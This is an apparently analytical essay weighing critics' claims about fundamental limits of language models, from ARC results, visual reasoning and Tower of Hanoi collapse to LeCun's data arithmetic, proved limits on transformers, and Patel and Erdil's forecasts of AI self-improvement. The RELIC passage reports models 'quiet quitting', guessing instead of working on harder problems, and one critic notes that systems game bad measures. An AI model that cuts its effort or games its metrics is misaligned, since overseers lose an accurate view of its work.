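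GPT-6 Astra's results are an imperfect test of Chollet's claim. ARC Prize measured a score of 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning turned off and the Standard harness, twice the 17.5% Astra got at the low reasoning setting. This seems to count against him, but Astra could still write notes and see what each action did, so it had many chances to work things out during the test. It had also received further training after pretraining. A cleaner test would give new puzzles to several models of different sizes straight after pretraining and require immediate answers. Outsiders can seldom do this because the leading companies rarely offer such models.

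*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes from ARC-AGI-2 that "scale alone does not yield systematic abstraction". Its system, which separates perception from symbolic rules, did better than a model given more computation at test time. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since reached 95.8%, but the claim is hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that score came from scale alone.

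Chollet's solution has held up less well than his diagnosis of the problem. In 2025 he proposed a system in which a neural network suggests building blocks and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by reasoning directly, without writing a program.

### Reasoning about pictures in words

Most reasoning models work through a problem in text, even when the problem is visual. In *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that text is "often a brittle interface" for tasks that involve changing a picture step by step, such as mentally rotating a shape. They suggest that models need something like visual imagery.

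Their test has 1,000 questions about pictures. GPT-5.2, the best commercial model they tried, got 40.3% right, while 20 people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 88.4%. Li and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on similar questions. In some versions they added a small component that learns to predict an internal representation of the picture that answers the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, overall and on the questions about visual search:

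| System | All questions | Visual search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| With ordinary training on similar questions | 62.3% | 41.9% |
| With the added component as well | 68.1% | 44.1% |
| Final version, with reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| People | 88.4% | 78.7% |

Ordinary training accounts for 27 of the 38 points gained, without any change to the network's design. A newer open model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 69.1% with ordinary training alone, slightly more than the older model reached with the added component. Much of the weakness therefore seems to have come from too little training, not from reasoning in text. The claim that reasoning in text causes the weakness has better support on visual search, where ordinary training added one point and the final version still scored 28 points below people.

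The test is also weak evidence about current models. The paper now cites work from September 2026, but GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, and scores on BabyVision, another visual test, rose steeply in the first half of 2026.

Other researchers dispute whether failures on picture puzzles show a lack of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), a model first describes each picture separately, then looks for the rule using only the descriptions. Because the model can't compare pictures during the first stage, the researchers can tell errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Perception was the main problem on all three sets of puzzles they tested. *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Vaishnav and Tammet, 2026) compares models that see the Bongard-LOGO drawings with models that receive symbols derived from them. *Stress-Testing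 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) adds that a five-year-old who beats a model at a visual task has a "500-million-year evolutionary head start" in visual processing.

Li and colleagues also blame the way models represent pictures, so these replies weaken their claim less than the broader claim in *A2RBench* (2026) that language models have "fundamental deficiencies in abstract reasoning". In that study, people scored 68.5% and models 39.8% on a sample of puzzles. But perception is a less plausible explanation for the study's finding that GPT-5's accuracy fell by 17.7% when the researchers replaced the familiar symbols in a puzzle with others and kept the rule.

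### Collapse on complex problems

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

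The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi test required a full list of moves. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, more than the models could write in one answer. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, models could write one.

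Lack of room doesn't explain everything, because models were already failing at around ten disks, when the puzzle takes only 1,023 moves. But a very small error rate can cause a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A person working without paper might do no better. This arithmetic can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, though.

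Petty (2026) found the same drop in effort on a different task, RELIC. The model receives the rules of an invented grammar and has to decide whether a string of symbols obeys them. For example, if the rules allow any number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, then "aabb" is valid and "aab" is not. Larger grammars and longer strings make the task harder. Even the most advanced reasoning models in the study did poorly. On harder problems they switched from working through an algorithm to guessing, which Petty calls "quiet quitting".

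RELIC avoids the objection about long answers because its answers are only yes or no. It is good evidence that the models tested did not put in the effort that harder problems needed, but that could be a habit from training, which developers might change. AI systems can sustain long reasoning on some problems. In autumn 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A system working on a proof can check and repair its steps, which the models may have failed to do on RELIC.

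### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency and continual learning often come up together in this debate. Sample efficiency means learning from few examples. Continual learning means keeping what one learns on the job, as an employee does, without a separate round of training.

Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Chollet in 2024, has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Patel suggests measuring progress partly by how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, since people do this much faster than AI.

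Patel said this on 24 November, almost three months after Astra played nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline. The gap Patel described had therefore already closed on small, turn-based games. The result counts against the idea that language models can't learn quickly from experience within a session. It doesn't show that they are sample-efficient overall, because the score doesn't account for the huge amount of data they were trained on. The test also doesn't measure whether, a month later, a model could still use what it had learned.

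mvakde goes further than Patel and writes that language models "are not sample efficient in any way". The argument starts from the fact that reasoning models did well on the first ARC test and then very badly on the second. If their training had given them a general ability to reason, mvakde says, it should have carried over. On this view, their later gains on the second test came from practice on similar puzzles.

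Yet mvakde had also underestimated existing methods, and was surprised when their own small transformer scored 44% on the first ARC test, which they had thought would need new ideas. mvakde is now "pretty sure" that a transformer trained in this way can reach 65%, partly because 55% of the puzzles were solved in at least one of several runs. The forecast has no date, but it specifies a score and a method, so it is easier to check than most claims about sample efficiency. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

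mvakde also doubts that a harness will solve continual learning. Some harnesses already save confirmed rules and useful scripts in files, so a model could in principle carry them from one job to the next. Whether that would amount to learning like an employee depends on how well the model uses thousands of old notes, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

### LeCun on text and the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. In a recent interview he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, sets out the calculation he used:

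- **A language model** trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which comes to 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100.
- **A four-year-old** has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. That makes 115 terabytes, which he also rounds to 100.

Since the two totals are about equal, the calculation can't show that language models get too little data. LeCun also has to assume that vision teaches things that text leaves out, such as an intuitive sense of physics and cause and effect. That is plausible, but counting bytes doesn't support it, because most of what a child sees is nearly the same from one moment to the next. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence, although they do have touch, hearing and the ability to act.

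LeCun had made a broader claim in Seoul on 12 October. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, reports that he accepted that language models capture knowledge from text, images and video, but said they lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. He said that AI can prove theorems, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports him saying that the models don't reliably predict the consequences of actions. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative called a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how an action will change its surroundings.

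LeCun said that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up, but he made a large exception for mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). The exception is sensible given recent results, but it makes the rule less useful for forecasting. If models have gone beyond existing knowledge in two fields, LeCun needs to explain why they won't do so in a third.

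Astra's results are relevant to his claim about consequences. According to ARC Prize, the model turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models" and used them to plan. This shows that a language model can learn what its actions do in a place it has never seen. The games are simple and always respond to an action in the same way, so the results are not evidence that Astra understands a real place such as a kitchen.

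Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October. They say that a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If so, size is a poor guide to that kind of knowledge, but a comparison between models can't establish that language models will never acquire that knowledge.

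Marcus, another longstanding critic, has recently written more about money than about limits. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats the claim that language models are unreliable, but accepts that they may be improving and doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. Even steadily improving scores might not refute this last claim, because it is about the pace of improvement.

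### What would refute these claims

None of the five claims has a deadline, and most were made without specifying what result would refute them. The refuting results in this table are therefore inferred from what each critic seems to mean.

| Claim | Systems and conditions | A result that would refute it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has plateaued | Models that answer without reasoning or training during the test | Larger pretrained models keep gaining on a new ARC-style test | Method |
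| Text is a poor medium for reasoning about pictures | Models that reason in text about picture questions | Such a model matches people on new kinds of picture question | Method, though hedged |
| Reasoning collapses on complex problems | Reasoning models without tools | Accuracy falls slowly, and effort keeps rising, as problems grow | Present failure, though many readers took it as a method claim |
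| Models can't learn from little data or on the job | Language models in ordinary use | A model learns a job as fast as a new employee and remembers it | Present failure |
| Text alone will never be enough | Models trained only on text | Such a model reaches human level | Method |

None of these claims rules out neural networks in principle. Li and colleagues and LeCun both propose a different neural network as the remedy, and Chollet's hybrid includes one. The current dispute is about which kind of network and training will work, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn questioned whether networks could explain thought at all.

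LeCun's claim about text may never be properly tested. The leading models already train on images too, and no company has much reason to stop training on images just to see whether text would have been enough.

### A proved limit on transformers

Mathematical limits are different because a valid proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved such a limit for transformers that answer in a single pass. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything these transformers can.

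A threshold circuit consists of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on the way from input to output. In rough outline, the proof works like this:

1. Each layer of a transformer handles all positions in the input at once, by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers.
2. A few levels of gates can do this arithmetic, however long the input is. A longer input needs more gates side by side, but not more levels.
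3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

The theorem assumes that the same network must handle inputs of every length. It also assumes limited precision, meaning the number of bits the network uses for each value grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

To see what this rules out, suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 2, then 5. Following it takes one step per swap. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, is faster and takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

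In 2023, most experts believed, but nobody had proved, that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can't solve this problem for lists of every length. If they were right, no fixed transformer can do it in one pass, though a large one might still handle every list of up to, say, 50 swaps.

The conclusion changes once the transformer can write down the ball's position after each swap. To get the next position, it needs only the last one and the next swap, which is easy in a single pass. A list of 1,000 swaps then takes 1,000 passes, so the total depth of the computation grows with the problem. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a general version, in which a transformer that writes enough steps can imitate any circuit with up to about that many gates. (Its internal representations have to grow slightly with the length of the input.)

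Tools also change the conclusion. The model can write a short program that loops through the swaps, and a computer can run it to do the step-by-step work. The program is the same length for ten swaps or a million. The 2023 theorem still holds for the transformer itself, but it no longer limits a transformer that can use a computer.

These proofs show what a model could do with suitable weights, but they don't show whether training will produce those weights. A model may have enough room to write out every step and still guess, as models did on RELIC.

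### Whether past failures count against new claims

The best argument for discounting new claims is that a failed test is expected whether or not a fundamental limit exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that today's models have such a limit in some area. Models with the limit will fail a new test of it, but models without it may still fail 90% of the time, because designers drop the tests that models pass. Seeing the models fail should then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only about 22%.

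The same kind of evidence accompanied the original claims about SCAN and ARC, and systems later passed both tests. AI progress in mathematics has been even faster. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Someone claiming a fundamental limit at any of the earlier points could have cited many failures.

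A real limit can also matter less than people expect. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. Patel doesn't dispute this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

Critics can reasonably reply that models passed many of the tests only after researchers changed the method, so the claims about the old method may have been right. ARC Prize notes that the best ARC contest entries of 2024 and 2025 relied partly on adapting to the puzzles during the test, whereas making models larger had done little. Counting every passed test as a refutation would mark Chollet wrong even though his diagnosis helped point to the solution. Similarly, a critic who says that the language models of 2026 need a new method for continual learning could be right even if a later system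 learns well on the job.

Critics can argue that a success came from a new method, but this argument is weaker when the change was small. OpenAI nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two memory settings that its products already used. mvakde thinks ARC Prize was too quick to credit the success of some tiny networks to repeated revision of their answers, since a plain transformer did as well without it. If critics count every small change as a new method, their claims about limits are almost impossible to disprove.

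Both arguments can be right, because the limits of one method don't determine how soon a better one will arrive, and a forecast depends mainly on that timing.

### How Patel and Erdil differ

Patel changed his forecast for AI progress in November 2026. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

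Patel still says current models are worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, where a researcher can try many combinations of known ideas and measure which ones work. A friend of his who works in AI says researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of its ingredients already existed. If AI takes over this work, Patel expects as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and he expects weaknesses such as poor learning on the job to disappear along the way.

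He also cites signs that the process has begun. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI helped with research. By Anthropic's own count, its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is deciding what to measure, because a system will learn to game a bad measure. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also described a study he had helped fund that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and computer-generated text.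 Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so Patel thinks AI could do it too. But a model that predicts text better may not generalise better, which was Chollet's complaint.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that research can speed itself up this much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI improves its own software so quickly that it becomes more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

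Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep the process going while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI has automated research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Although they agree about much of what current models can and can't do, they disagree about how fast the next methods will come.

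The outcome will be weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Erdil's 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecast of just over 50% would score about 0.25 either way. They would also need a rule for deciding when AI is more competent than any human expert.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any Steam game would extend Astra's results from small puzzle games to commercial ones. Folding laundry would test LeCun's point about household tasks, and if a language model controlled the robot, success would be evidence against his view of what such models lack.
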